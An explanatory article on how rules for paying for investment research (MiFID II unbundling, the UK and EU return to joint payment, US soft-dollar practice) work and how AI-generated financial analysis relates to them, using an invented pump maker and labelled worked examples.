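# How rules on paying for investment research shape AI-generated financial analysis

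## How investment research is produced and used

Investment research is analysis of companies, securities and markets that helps investors decide what to buy, hold or sell. Much of it comes from banks and brokers, which for decades supplied it to fund managers and recovered the cost through trading commissions instead of billing for it. In 2018 the European Union made managers pay for research separately from trading, a rule that the UK relaxed in 2024 and the EU in 2026. Over the same years, generative AI, which writes text on request, made it cheap to turn a company's accounts into something that looks like an analyst's report.

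### One report, from the accounts to the trade

The people who write investment research and the people who use it to invest mostly work for different firms. The sell side consists of the banks and brokers that produce research and execute trades for investors. An example is a London broker that publishes reports on engineering companies and also buys and sells their shares on a pension fund's orders. The buy side consists of the asset managers, pension funds and hedge funds that use research to invest, such as a firm that manages teachers' retirement savings. *UK Investment Research Review* (Kent, 2023), a study for the British government, also describes independent research firms, which execute no trades, and firms that companies pay to write about them. Large asset managers also employ their own analysts and generally keep their work within the firm.

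Harrow Pumps, an invented company, makes pumps for water utilities. Its revenue last year was £500 million, and it has 100 million shares trading in London at 525p each. A sell-side analyst who follows Harrow starts with its filings: the annual report, the half-year results and the notes on debt and pensions. She also listens to the results call, compares Harrow with its competitors and perhaps rings a few of its customers.

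She also talks to the company's executives. *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell‐Side Financial Analysts* (Brown, Call and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 365 analysts and 18 follow-up interviews. According to IR Impact's *Inside the black box of analyst decision making* (2014), a trade-press account of that survey and a companion survey of the buy side, sell-side analysts ranked private communication with management above their own primary research, recent earnings and the latest annual and quarterly filings. The law in most large markets forbids executives to give one analyst price-sensitive facts they haven't made public, so she mostly gets context, such as which of last year's problems management regards as over.

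She enters all this in a spreadsheet. She expects revenue to grow by 6% and the operating margin, the percentage of revenue left after running costs, to be 12%. Similar companies trade at about 14 times their expected earnings per share, so she applies the same multiple to Harrow. Her firm gives a "buy" rating to any share it expects to gain more than 15% over the next year.

| Harrow Pumps, next year (invented figures) | Analyst's forecast | With a margin one point lower |
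|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £530m | £530m |
| Operating profit | £63.6m | £58.3m |
| Profit after £3.6m interest and 25% tax | £45m | £41m |
| Earnings per share | 45p | 41p |
| Price target (14 × earnings per share) | 630p | 574p |
| Gain over the current 525p | 20% | 9% |
| Rating | Buy | Hold |

The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the margin and the multiple takes judgement. A change of one percentage point in the margin is enough to turn a buy rating into a hold, so most of a good report justifies those two numbers.

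FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, the rule that applies to American brokers, requires a reasonable basis for every rating and price target, a clear explanation of the valuation method and a fair account of the risks. The company under study may see a draft only to check facts. Brokers must also define their ratings in each report. Readers need these definitions because the same word can mean different things at different firms, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission warns in *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*.

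A price target is an opinion, and often a poor prediction. Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) collected professional reports on 25 large American companies from the first half of fiscal 2025 for *Deep FinResearch Bench*. For one of the two research firms in their sample, the share price reached the target within six months in 40% of cases, and the target was on average 30% away from the price at the end of the six months.

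A portfolio manager on the buy side now receives the report on Harrow. She has other brokers' reports on the same company and perhaps an in-house analyst, who will go back to the filings. Buy-side analysts in the surveys that IR Impact describes found recent annual and quarterly reports more useful for their recommendations than results calls or management's earnings guidance. The manager may ignore the rating and still value the report for its spreadsheet or for an explanation of how water utilities order pumps. In this case she finds the margin forecast convincing and orders 400,000 shares, worth £2.1 million.

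### Measuring research and the market it serves

Coverage is the number of analysts who regularly publish forecasts on a company; if three brokers follow Harrow, its coverage is three. *MiFID II research unbundling*, a working paper from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, puts the average at 5.4 analysts for European companies between 2015 and 2019, with a maximum of 42. Company size explains much of the variation. Kent found that British companies worth more than about £1 billion were generally well covered and smaller ones poorly covered, because few investors trade small companies' shares and covering them does not pay for an analyst's time. Harrow, at £525 million, is below that threshold.

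Forecast accuracy is how close an analyst's earnings forecast comes to the reported figure. If Harrow earns 42p a share against a forecast of 45p, the analyst missed by 3p, or about 7%. Researchers like this measure because the data exist for thousands of companies and nobody has to judge prose. But it is narrow, because an analyst can score well by copying the company's own guidance, which tells readers nothing new. Analysts may also get no credit for correctly identifying a failing business two years early.

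Liquidity is how easily investors can trade a share without moving its price. Harrow's shares are liquid if the manager can sell all 400,000 in a morning with little effect on the price. One common measure is the bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller will accept, say 524p and 526p. Amzallag and colleagues also use the turnover ratio and the Amihud ratio, which divides the size of a share's price move by the volume traded. These measures can give conflicting results, since a share with a narrow spread for small orders may still move sharply in price when a large one arrives.

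Price efficiency is how fully and quickly a price reflects available information. If Harrow loses a contract worth 20p a share, an efficient price falls by about 20p within minutes of the news, and an inefficient one drifts down over several weeks.

Research plausibly improves market liquidity and efficiency by giving more investors a reason to trade and information to trade on. Kent holds that research supports liquidity but isn't its main driver, and that investors' interest in a market also attracts analysts to it. A simple correlation between analyst coverage and liquidity is therefore weak evidence that coverage causes liquidity.

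### Why research came free with trading

A broker's commission can cover research, such as the report on Harrow, as well as execution. Suppose that executing the manager's £2.1 million order costs 0.05%, or £1,050, and that the broker charges a commission of 0.15%, or £3,150. The extra £2,100 pays for research. The industry usually calls this joint payment for research and execution "bundling". Kent recounts that British brokers once also used the surplus to supply fund managers with information technology, though research was always the most common use. Columbia Business School's *Unbundling of Analyst Research* (2020) describes the broker's offer as "if you trade with me, the research is gratis."

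Paying for research through trading commissions suited both brokers and fund managers. Good research attracted orders for brokers, and managers who traded heavily paid more without negotiating over what a report was worth. Managers benefited because commissions came out of their investors' funds, whereas a research subscription would have come out of their own firms' revenue. Investors who checked would have seen only a trading cost. According to Columbia Business School's summary of work by the economists Yifeng Guo and Lira Mota, managers could pass the cost to end investors, did not worry much about quality and sometimes overcharged.

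Amzallag and colleagues name two conflicts of interest that the 2018 rule was meant to remove. One concerns where the manager sends her trades. She owes her clients best execution, meaning the best result she can reasonably get for them on price, cost and speed. A rival broker with no research department might be able to buy the Harrow shares at 524p, while the broker whose analyst she relies on would get them at 526p. If she stays with the research broker, her clients lose £8,000 on 400,000 shares and her firm keeps its access to the analyst. She may believe, perhaps rightly, that the research is worth it to her clients, but they cannot check because one commission covers everything.

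The other conflict of interest is the analyst's. If her employer earns money when clients trade, a report that prompts no trades earns nothing. The SEC points out that a positive report can bring in commissions by prompting purchases and sales. Analysts have more reason to be optimistic than pessimistic, because anyone with cash can act on a "buy", whereas a "sell" mainly interests people who already hold the share. Concern for reputation works against this bias, since a broker whose tips lose money will eventually lose clients, but how strongly it does so is an empirical question.

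Sell-side analysts also face a conflict of interest that paying separately for research does not remove. The broker's investment bankers may want Harrow as a client, and Harrow would prefer a positive report. FINRA requires brokers to prohibit promises of favourable research and to ban analyst pay tied to specific banking deals.

### Telling a rule's effect from everything else

Kent found that British research had begun to decline well before the 2018 rule, along with commission rates. Anyone who simply compared the number of analysts before and after the rule would therefore attribute an existing trend to it. Most of the later evidence uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one.

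| Analysts per company (invented figures) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU companies, subject to the rule | 10.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| US companies, not subject to it | 9.0 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| Difference between the two changes | | | −1.5 |

Coverage of EU companies fell by 2.0 analysts. American companies lost 0.5 without any such rule, so the method takes 0.5 as what would have happened in Europe anyway and attributes the remaining 1.5 to the rule. The two groups need not start at the same level. In a regression the same idea reads

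*y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *g*ₜ + *β*(affectedᵢ × afterₜ) + *e*ᵢₜ

where *y*ᵢₜ is the coverage of company *i* in month *t*, *a*ᵢ absorbs whatever is permanently different about each company, *g*ₜ absorbs whatever happened to all of them in that month, and *e*ᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient *β* is the estimate, −1.5 in the table.

The method depends on the assumption that both groups would have moved in parallel without the rule. Researchers can check whether they did in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to. *β* also includes the effect of any other shock that hits only Europe at the same time, and it is distorted by leakage, where the rule affects the American group too. Guo and Mota compared EU with US companies, and Columbia Business School notes that banks and managers were starting to adapt their practices worldwide to the European rule. If the rule caused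 0.3 of the American decline in the table, Europe would have declined by only 0.2 without it, and the true effect was −1.8.

A study's comparison group also determines which question the study answers. Amzallag and colleagues compared small European companies with large ones. Because the rule applied to both, their estimate shows whether small companies fared worse or better than large ones, but it cannot by itself show how much research the rule removed overall.

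### What a language model does with a filing

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to estimate which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. Given Harrow's annual report and a question about it, the model splits the text into fragments, converts each into a list of numbers and calculates how the fragments relate to one another. It then produces an answer one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. If asked for last year's revenue, the model will usually give £500 million, because that figure appears next to the word "revenue" in the text. The same procedure can produce a plausible figure that appears nowhere in the report.

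Developers therefore supplement the model with a search tool to fetch documents, a calculator or programming language for arithmetic, and links back to the source page. Haque and colleagues, who work at JPMorgan Chase, describe "deep research" agents that break a task into parts, choose sources, run smaller analyses such as an earnings forecast, and merge the results into a structured report. Commercial versions have developed quickly. Markets Media's *Anthropic introduces agents for financial services* lists an "earnings reviewer" that processes transcripts and filings, updates financial models, and flags changes that matter to an investment case. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* announced a product that combines built-in financial data with the company's GPT-6 Astra model for research, modelling, and client-ready documents.

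AI-assisted and AI-written analysis differ in whether a model drafts the whole report. In AI-assisted analysis, a human analyst uses generative AI and signs the result. *What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process* (Lozovoy, 2026) describes such a process, which Lozovoy's team ran for one quarter on about twenty companies. The team kept evidence from filings separate from calculations and kept investment judgement identifiable as judgement. In AI-written analysis, a model produces the finished text from source documents with no human drafting step. The report is still AI-written if an analyst later approves and signs it. Haque and colleagues had agents write a report in this way for each professional report in their sample, using instructions modelled on the structure of the original.

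Outsiders find that distinction hard to observe. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) tests 32,516 analyst reports from 2023 and 2024 with software that detects machine-written text. The software found such text in 105 reports, about 0.3%, and classed 29 as fully machine-generated. Those years are early in the adoption of generative AI, and a text detector misses AI use by an analyst who has a model search filings or build a spreadsheet and then writes every sentence herself. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) uses difference-in-differences to compare reports that cite FactSet, a financial data service that added generative AI in December 2023, with reports that rely on other services. It calls the FactSet reports issued after that date "AI-assisted", but states that the label means access to the tool and not proof that anyone used it.

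Brokers may not have decided what limits to set on AI. In October 2026, China's securities industry association told its members that firms had generally set no boundaries for its use in research reports, according to Eastmoney's *中证协报告：禁止分析师直接采信AI生成的未经核验内容* (2026). The association said analysts must not adopt a model's data, opinions or conclusions without verifying them.

The 2018 rule left the cost of writing a report on Harrow roughly unchanged but changed who saw the bill. Generative AI cuts the cost of writing, but the portfolio manager still has to find time to read the report, and somebody still has to check it. Changing the price buyers face may not have the same effects as changing producers' costs, so the results of the European experiment can't be assumed to apply to AI. The question is how much we can learn from experience with pricing research about analysis that costs little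 to generate.

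## What the payment rules require, from the 2018 separation to the 2026 return of joint payment

The European rule of 2018 is part of MiFID II, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, which the EU adopted in 2014 and applied from January 2018. Article 24 obliges investment firms to act in their clients' best interests and limits what they may accept from anyone else. Lawyers call a benefit that might sway a firm against its clients an inducement. Free research from a broker who hopes for the manager's orders could have this effect, so the EU treated outside research as an inducement unless the manager paid for it in an approved way. The European Commission set out the approved ways in Article 13 of Delegated Directive 2017/593, a more detailed law that sits under MiFID II. ESMA lists two of them, the firm's own resources and a separate research payment account. Brokers had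 to charge for execution and research separately.

Suppose a €500 million pension fund hires an asset manager, who trades €400 million of shares for it in a year at a commission of 10 basis points, or 0.10%. The commissions come to €400,000, of which €160,000 pays for executing the trades and €240,000 pays for research. The research charge is 6 basis points of the value traded, or 4.8 basis points of the fund's assets. Before 2018, the pension fund paid the full €400,000 and saw it as a single trading cost.

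### Paying separately

If the manager uses its own resources, the pension fund's commissions fall to €160,000 and the manager pays the €240,000 for research itself. With an annual fee of 0.5%, or €2.5 million, research takes almost a tenth of what the manager earns from this client. Most British fund managers chose this route, according to *Investment research payment optionality for fund managers* (2025), a policy statement by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator. The client saves money unless the manager raises its fee, but only the manager sees what research costs, because research is now one of its overheads. Respondents to the FCA's consultation complained that the reform had not made research prices more transparent, and their complaint was reasonable for this route.

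Under a research payment account, the client pays for research up to a set limit. The manager estimates how much outside research it needs for the year, agrees the charge with the pension fund in their contract and deducts it at agreed intervals. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2026/374* (2026), which rewrote Article 13 but kept most of the account's original conditions, forbids managers to link the charge to the volume or value of trades or to collect more than the budget. If the manager in the example spends only €200,000, it must refund the remaining €40,000 or take it off the next year's charge. It can raise the budget only after clearly telling clients, and it can't use the money for its own analysts.

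When a manager uses such an account, its clients learn the budget and their own estimated charge in advance, and the total cost every year. They can also ask which providers the manager paid, how much it paid them in total and what they supplied. No other arrangement in the EU gives clients as much information. But in the FCA's *Payment Optionality for Investment Research* (2024), firms describe the accounts as complex and resource-intensive. This work fell mainly on smaller firms, which have fewer staff to do it. The FCA found that they were the main users of the accounts because they were less able to absorb the cost of research.

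### The exemption for smaller companies

In 2021 the EU made an exception that let managers pay jointly again for research on companies whose market value had not exceeded €1 billion over the previous 36 months. Britain made a similar exception that year, with a ceiling of £200 million. A manager in Paris could therefore have paid jointly for research on Harrow Pumps, the invented company worth £525 million, but a manager in London could not.

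Hardly anyone used it. A manager would have needed one billing arrangement for research on Harrow and another for research on a large bank, often from the same broker. McCann FitzGerald's *The Long and Winding Road (Back) to Bundling* (2026), a briefing by an Irish law firm, reports that most firms preferred to keep paying separately for all research. The FCA also found that few firms used the British version, which it deleted in 2024. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2811* (2024) acknowledges that the decline of investment research had not slowed.

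### The conflict with American law

By contrast, Section 28(e) of the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 protects a manager who pays more than the lowest available commission, as long as the manager decides in good faith that the commission is reasonable for the execution and research it buys. An American manager in the example could pay €400,000 for trades that cost €160,000 to execute and justify the €240,000 difference by the research. The manager would have to disclose the practice and the conflict of interest to clients, but not that amount.

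Some American managers can spend the research part of a commission only with the broker who executed the trade, which the FCA calls full bundling. Many others use a commission sharing agreement, in which the broker sets part of the commission aside to pay any research provider the manager chooses. The manager in the example might direct €110,000 to the executing broker's own analysts, €90,000 to another bank and €40,000 to an independent firm. It can then send orders to whichever broker trades best without losing access to the research it wants. The amount available for research still depends on how much the manager trades, so trading twice as much doubles it.

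Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an American broker need not register as an investment adviser if its advice is incidental to its brokerage and it receives no "special compensation" for that advice. A separate payment for research can count as special compensation. Many American brokers therefore risked having to register as advisers if they accepted the separate payments that MiFID II required European managers to make.

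In 2017 the SEC issued a no-action letter that let American brokers take separate payments from EU and UK managers without registering. That relief expired in July 2023. The FCA found only limited evidence that British managers were harmed by the expiry. Some firms avoided the problem by moving the contracts to London, where brokers could accept cash, according to Castine's *Global CSA Trends and Insights*, a vendor's podcast.

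### The British version of joint payment

Kent's review, published in the month the American relief ended, recommended that Britain let managers combine the two payments again. The FCA's rules, which took effect on 1 August 2024, keep the two older routes and add joint payment as a third. Many of its conditions come from the rules for the research payment account.

The manager must set a research budget at least once a year, based on the research it expects to need, not on how much it expects to trade. It must have a method for calculating the research cost and identifying it separately within the commission. It also needs a structure for dividing the money among providers, including independent ones, which rules out full bundling. It must allocate costs fairly among clients, so that one client doesn't pay for research that mostly helps another. Once a year it must assess the value, quality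 and use of the research it bought and make sure the charges are reasonable compared with those for similar services.

Clients receive an estimate of the annual cost beforehand and the actual total afterwards, as a separate item. The manager may not count research as a reason for choosing a broker when it judges best execution. If the 526p broker in the Harrow example has the better analyst, the manager still has to explain why it didn't buy at 524p.

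The British budget is less strict than the one for a research payment account. A manager may exceed it if the manager's written policy sets out what happens in that case and what clients will be told. The FCA also relaxed some of its plans after consulting the industry. Managers must disclose the types of research provider they use, rather than their most significant providers, as the FCA had first proposed. The FCA had also planned to require managers to benchmark research prices, but now only suggests this as one way to show that charges are reasonable.

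These rules covered managers who run a separate portfolio for each client, such as the pension fund's. Managers of pooled funds, in which many investors own units, had to wait until 9 May 2025. They may set one budget across several funds, since the same report on water utilities can serve all of them, but they must assess the value of research for each fund. The FCA classed the switch to joint payment as a "significant" change for authorised funds, so the manager must notify unitholders and get the regulator's approval. One respondent wanted it classed as "fundamental", which would have given unitholders a vote. Others replied that a vote would probably stop managers from switching.

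### The EU version

The EU's Directive 2024/2811, part of a package called the Listing Act, abolished the €1 billion ceiling with effect from 6 June 2026. Managers may now pay jointly for research on a company of any size. The amended Article 24 asks less of them than the FCA does:

- The manager and the broker must agree on a method of payment, including how the total cost of research is "generally taken into account" in the charges.
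- The manager must tell clients whether it pays jointly or separately and give them its policy, which has to cover conflicts of interest.
- Every year it must assess the quality, usability and value of the research and whether it can contribute to better investment decisions.
- It must record the total cost of outside research, where it knows that cost, and give clients the figure once a year if they ask.

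The joint-payment rules do not require a budget or regulate how costs are shared among clients. *European Commission consults on MiFID II research provisions amendments*, a note on the draft by the law firm Linklaters, calls these rules "quite light-touch" compared with the "onerous" British ones.

The words "where known" weaken the last condition. If a broker quotes 10 basis points for everything, and the two firms agree only that the rate reflects access to research, the manager has no figure of €240,000 to record or to give a client who asks. It isn't clear whether supervisors would accept such a vague agreement. According to A&O Shearman's *ESMA publishes technical advice on research provisions under MiFID Delegated Directive*, ESMA had advised that the agreement should also stop managers from substantially overpaying for the research part. The final text has no such clause.

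The annual assessment applies however the manager pays for research. The European Commission requires "robust quality criteria" but leaves firms to write them. A manager who finds the research inadequate must act, for example by asking the provider to improve it, dropping it or choosing another provider. Some people who commented on the draft asked for more safeguards. The Commission replied that the quality requirements were enough, in the memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) .../... amending Delegated Directive (EU) 2017/593* (2026), the version sent to national governments. ESMA had already decided that requiring managers to compare each provider's research with that of others would be too burdensome. A manager can therefore meet the assessment requirement without finding out whether a cheaper provider would have done as well.

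The rules are lighter for research from independent firms. If the provider executes no trades and belongs to no group that does, the manager only has to include the provider's research in the annual assessment.

A directive works through national laws, and member states were supposed to apply this one's changes from 6 June 2026. The Commission's detailed rules appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 2 June and entered into force on 22 June, more than two weeks after that deadline. McCann FitzGerald could find no sign of Irish legislation at the time. By mid-July, the Commission had begun legal action against 18 of the 27 member states, according to MLex's *Most EU countries face legal action over incomplete Listing Act rollout* (2026).

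| Position in July 2026 | Member states, from most to least populous |
|---|---|
| Facing action over incomplete transposition | France, Spain, Poland, Romania, the Netherlands, Belgium, Czechia, Portugal, Greece, Hungary, Bulgaria, Denmark, Ireland, Croatia, Slovenia, Latvia, Cyprus, Malta |
| Not on the Commission's list | Germany, Italy, Sweden, Austria, Finland, Slovakia, Lithuania, Estonia, Luxembourg |

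The nine countries not on the list had presumably reported that their laws were complete. Mondaq's *Luxembourg law transposing MiFID III, the new Listing Directive* describes the law Luxembourg has adopted. The action concerned the Listing Act as a whole, so a country on the list may have changed its research rules but missed another requirement. The 18 listed countries had two months to respond, and some have probably completed their laws since.

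### Research that the company pays for

The Listing Act also covers research paid for by the company it is about. Harrow might pay a research firm to write about it because too few brokers do. Investors then get a free report from an analyst whose customer is Harrow.

Under EU rules, investment firms may call a report that a company has paid for "issuer-sponsored research" only if its producer follows an EU code of conduct, and the front page must say so prominently. Other reports that companies pay for count as marketing communications. The directive requires the code to set standards of independence and objectivity and procedures for identifying, preventing and disclosing conflicts of interest. National supervisors can suspend the distribution of reports that break the code and warn the public about them. Companies may also file labelled reports with the EU's planned central database of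 company information, although these reports don't get the same regulatory scrutiny as ordinary investment research.

The Commission adopted the code on 21 May 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Firms that distribute labelled research must obtain enough information to check that it complies, and otherwise may not distribute it under the label. ESMA found only one national code to build on, a French charter of good practice. Britain's payment rules contain no equivalent code. Respondents raised the subject with the FCA, which left it out of the reform.

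### Who bears the €240,000 and who can see it

The table shows how each arrangement applies to the pension fund. The last column shows what happens if the manager doubles its trading to €800 million but needs no more research.

| Arrangement | Who pays the €240,000 | What the pension fund can find out | If trading doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint payment before 2018 | The pension fund | One commission total of €400,000 | Research money rises to €480,000 |
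| Manager's own resources | The manager | Nothing about research costs | No change |
| Research payment account | The pension fund | Budget in advance, total every year, details on request | No change, because the budget is a ceiling |
| UK joint payment | The pension fund | Estimate in advance, total every year, types of provider | Anything above the budget triggers the manager's overspending policy and a notice to the client |
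| EU joint payment | The pension fund | Payment method and policy; the total on request, if the manager knows it | Research money can rise to €480,000 |
| US practice under Section 28(e) | The pension fund | That commissions buy research, but not the sum | Research money can rise to €480,000 |

In the EU and US rows, the manager's general duties to its client still apply. A manager who let the bill double for no reason would struggle to defend it, but the client would have to notice the increase first.

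A serious argument for joint payment is that managers buy research to invest their clients' money better, so it is reasonable for clients to pay for it. Managers who pay out of their own profits have a reason to buy too little, especially in a bad year. S&P Global's *Joint Payments and the Future of Research Funding* (2026) reports that participants at industry events made this point about budgets in difficult markets. The FCA put more weight on competition. It expects small and fast-growing managers to benefit most, because joint payment is easier to run than a research payment account. It also wants British managers to be able to buy American research in the way American brokers sell it.

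Supporters also point to spending. Markets Media's *US Investment Research Budgets Recover Post-MiFID II* (2026) reports a survey of 50 large managers by Substantive Research, a company that sells data on research prices. Among those with more than $150 billion of assets, American firms spent on average $8.6 million a year more on research than European ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both sides of the argument would expect managers to spend more when clients pay. Budgets alone don't show whether Europeans buy too little research or Americans buy too much with their clients' money.

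Better Finance's *Feedback on the Draft Delegated Directive amending MiFID II* (2025) sets out the main objection to the EU version. Better Finance, a federation of investors and users of financial services, argues that the EU has replaced a structural barrier between trading and research with internal procedures that clients can't inspect. It expects joint payment to become standard, with small investors unknowingly subsidising research through higher trading fees. It also fears that managers will use the annual assessment to justify bulk payments to large brokers, leaving less for independent firms. Those firms already receive only 9% of the average research budget in Substantive Research's survey.

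Better Finance asked the Commission to require every manager who pays jointly to publish an estimated split between execution and research. Suppose two managers each run €500 million. One charges a fee of 50 basis points, pays for research itself and spends 3.2 basis points of the fund's assets on execution, for a total of 53.2. The other charges 48 basis points and pays jointly, with commissions of 8 basis points, for a total of 56. A client who adds up the charges will see that the second manager costs more despite its lower fee, but without a split can't tell whether the difference went on research or on poor trading.

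The Commission did not adopt the proposal. It considered further amendments either unnecessary or inconsistent with the parent directive, which does entitle clients to a figure only "if known". But impracticality is a weak defence, and Better Finance has the stronger argument on this point, since the FCA already requires British managers to identify the research cost separately.

Neither the British nor the EU conditions oblige a manager to cut its fee when it moves from paying for research out of its own resources to joint payment. If the manager in the example makes this change and leaves its fee at 0.5%, the pension fund pays €240,000 more and the manager's profit rises by the same amount. One respondent asked the FCA to have clients reimbursed for research spending, but the FCA thought this unnecessary given its other safeguards. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the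 FCA, opposed joint payment altogether. The sums may be smaller than in the example. A November 2025 report published on Mondo Visione mentions adding "a couple of basis points" to commissions. At two basis points the pension fund would pay €80,000 a year, which is still a price rise that the manager has to explain.

### Take-up so far

Managers expected the change to go quickly. In a July 2025 survey by Substantive Research, 87% of respondents predicted that clients would fund at least half of all research budgets within two years, according to Markets Media's *MiFID II Reversal As Europe Moves Back To CSAs* (2025). Mike Carrodus (2026), who runs Substantive Research, wrote in summer 2026 that some smaller firms had switched but no large one had. He said many were ready but wanted another firm to go first, because no manager wants to be the only one telling clients that their trading costs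 are about to rise. Carrodus sells services to these firms and favours the change, which makes his admission that it may never happen more credible.

Audience polls at S&P Global's events support this account. Client acceptance was named as the biggest remaining obstacle by 57.1% of respondents, operational complexity by 20% and internal governance by 2.9%. The percentages fit an audience of about 35 people, so the exact figures mean little, but the order is plausible. The British conditions evidently do not hold most firms back, though some complained about them during the consultation. Managers seem to think they can follow the rules, but they are less sure they can persuade a pension fund to start paying for research again after it stopped in 2018.

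Official evidence will take longer. The European Parliament and Council have told ESMA to report by December 2028 on the share of joint and separate payments, the cost and quality of research, and the effect on execution. The FCA has said it may repeat its survey of managers after a reasonable period, such as five years. According to Carrodus, managers are already waiting for the FCA to indicate what commission money may buy, in particular whether it may buy alternative data and AI tools as well as analysts' reports.

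## Why charging for information changes how much of it is produced

A broker spends almost the same on a report about Harrow Pumps whether one fund manager reads it or a hundred do, because the analyst's salary and data are fixed costs. A producer that only has to recover its costs can therefore charge each buyer less as the number of buyers grows. *Information Markets and the Comovement of Asset Prices* (Veldkamp, 2005) gives the example of the *Wall Street Journal*, which costs less than a specialist newsletter for investors, which in turn costs less than paying an analyst for exclusive research.

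Research also loses value as more investors act on it. Suppose an analyst works out from public tender documents that Harrow will probably lose a contract worth 20p a share. A manager with 400,000 shares who is the only reader of the report can sell near 525p and avoid a loss of about £80,000. If ten read it, their selling pushes the price towards 505p before most of them have finished. Investors who never paid for the report then learn something from the lower price.

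### The Grossman–Stiglitz argument

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), the economists Grossman and Stiglitz showed that when information costs money, prices cannot reveal all of it, but some traders will still pay for it. If prices revealed everything, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who looked up the price for free, so nobody would pay. But if nobody paid, prices would reveal nothing, and the first trader to buy research would profit from it.

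Their way out is to let prices reveal part of what informed traders know. In their model a share pays *u* = *θ* + *ε*. Traders can learn *θ* at a cost *c*, and nobody can learn *ε*. A fraction *λ* of traders pay, and the rest see only the price. The number of shares on offer, *x*, also varies for reasons unrelated to the company, as when a pension fund sells to pay pensions. A trader who sees the price fall can't tell whether someone has found bad news or needed cash. What the price reveals is

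*w* = *θ* − (*aσ*²/*λ*)(*x* − *x̄*)

where *a* is traders' aversion to risk, *σ*² is the variance of *ε*, and *x̄* is the average supply. When more traders pay for information, *λ* rises, the noise term shrinks and the price becomes a better guide to *θ*.

Traders keep buying information until those who have paid and those who haven't expect to be equally well off. At that point

1 − *ρ*² = (e^(2*ac*) − 1)/*n*

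Here *ρ*² measures how closely the price tracks *θ*, with 1 meaning perfectly, and *n* is the variance of *θ* divided by that of *ε*. If *n* is 1 and *a* × *c* is 0.1, *ρ*² is 0.78. Halving the cost of information raises *ρ*² to 0.89, but it stays below 1 as long as information costs anything.

The amount of noise does not appear in this formula. Noisier trading makes it harder to infer research findings from the price, which makes research more profitable, so more traders buy it until the price is as informative as before. A higher research cost has no such offset, so a payment rule that makes managers bear that cost for the first time should leave fewer of them informed and prices less accurate.

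The paradox depends partly on how the model treats risk. Grossman and Stiglitz assumed that investors' appetite for risk doesn't change with their wealth. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) drops that assumption and finds that some investors will pay for information even when there is no noise, because the price combines their knowledge imperfectly. Even then, research is profitable only where prices reflect information incompletely. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, applies similar reasoning to investors who use AI on public records. In his simulated market, the benefit of upgrading to a stronger model fell by 44% as more investors adopted it, because prices already reflected much of the analysis.

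Grossman and Stiglitz say they have not shown whether more informative prices are worth their cost to society. Most of the dispute over paying for research is about that question.

### Joint payment as a subsidy

Oxera's *Unbundling* (2019), a briefing by an economics consultancy, traces joint payment to the fixed commissions of the 1960s and 1970s. Brokers could not compete on price, so they competed by adding services. Joint payment continued after fixed commissions ended.

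Joint payment acted as a subsidy for research because clients bore the cost. Suppose an eighth broker's coverage of a large bank costs €20,000 a year and is worth €5,000 to managers' clients. Managers who had to pay for it themselves would drop it. Under joint payment, they could keep it by sending that broker a few more orders.

The FCA put British dealing commission, which covered both execution and research, at around £3 billion a year in 2015. When it reviewed 17 managers in 2013 and 2014, it found that at 11 of them the amount of research bought with commission still depended on how much they traded. Only two met the standard it expected. *The Value of Intermediation in the Stock Market* (Di Maggio, Egan and Franzoni, 2021) used more than 300 million institutional trades to estimate what investors value in a broker. Research accounted for about half of that value, but the paper also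 estimated that bundling research with execution let funds under-report their management fees by 10%. According to CFA Institute's *To Bundle or Not to Bundle*, which summarises a literature review, most studies found that paying for research through commissions harmed investors.

A subsidy can still be useful if people would otherwise buy too little, and there are two reasons to think they would. The first is how managers are paid. Take the €500 million pension fund whose manager charges 0.5% a year. A research service that costs €20,000 and adds €200,000 to the fund is well worth buying for the client, but it raises the manager's fee by only €1,000 a year. Unless better results bring in new clients, a manager who has to pay with its own money will refuse to buy it. Horan and Johnsen (2004), in *Does Soft Dollar Brokerage Benefit Portfolio Investors*, therefore ask whether joint payment,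 which Americans call "soft dollars", is a conflict of interest or a solution to one.

The other reason is that research helps people who never buy it. Oxera argues that coverage makes shares easier to trade and lets companies raise money more cheaply, and that producers supply too little research because they can't charge for these benefits. It cites Kelly and Ljungqvist, who found that share prices fell by an average of 1.1% on news that a company had lost all its coverage. A fall of that size would reduce Harrow's market value by about £5.8 million, far more than an analyst costs. This comparison exaggerates the loss to society, since later buyers pay less for the shares, but it suggests that companies have good reason to want analysts.

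Joint payment was a poor way to fund these wider benefits. It tied research funding to trading, which is heaviest in the shares of large companies, where one more analyst adds the least.

### When coverage stops paying

Suppose a broker spends €25,000 a year covering a small company in Milan, and five clients pay €6,000 each for the research. Revenue is €30,000, so the broker covers the company. If the clients cut their research budgets by 25% and spread the cut evenly, each pays €4,500. Revenue falls to €22,500, below the €25,000 cost, and the broker stops covering the company. The FCA estimated that research budgets fell by 20–30%, according to Markets Media's *MiFID II unbundling damaged research and liquidity in London's main market*, so a cut of this size is realistic.

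Coverage of this company would end if clients cut their payments by more than 17%, or if one of the five left, because the other four would pay only €24,000 and the analyst costs €25,000. The table compares this company with two others, assuming the same cost per analyst and an initial payment of €6,000 per client.

| Invented company | Clients | Revenue before | Analysts it supports | Revenue after a 25% cut | Analysts it supports |
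|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small company in Milan | 5 | €30,000 | 1 | €22,500 | 0 |
| Small company in Turin | 7 | €42,000 | 1 | €31,500 | 1 |
| Large bank | 40 | €240,000 | 9 | €180,000 | 7 |

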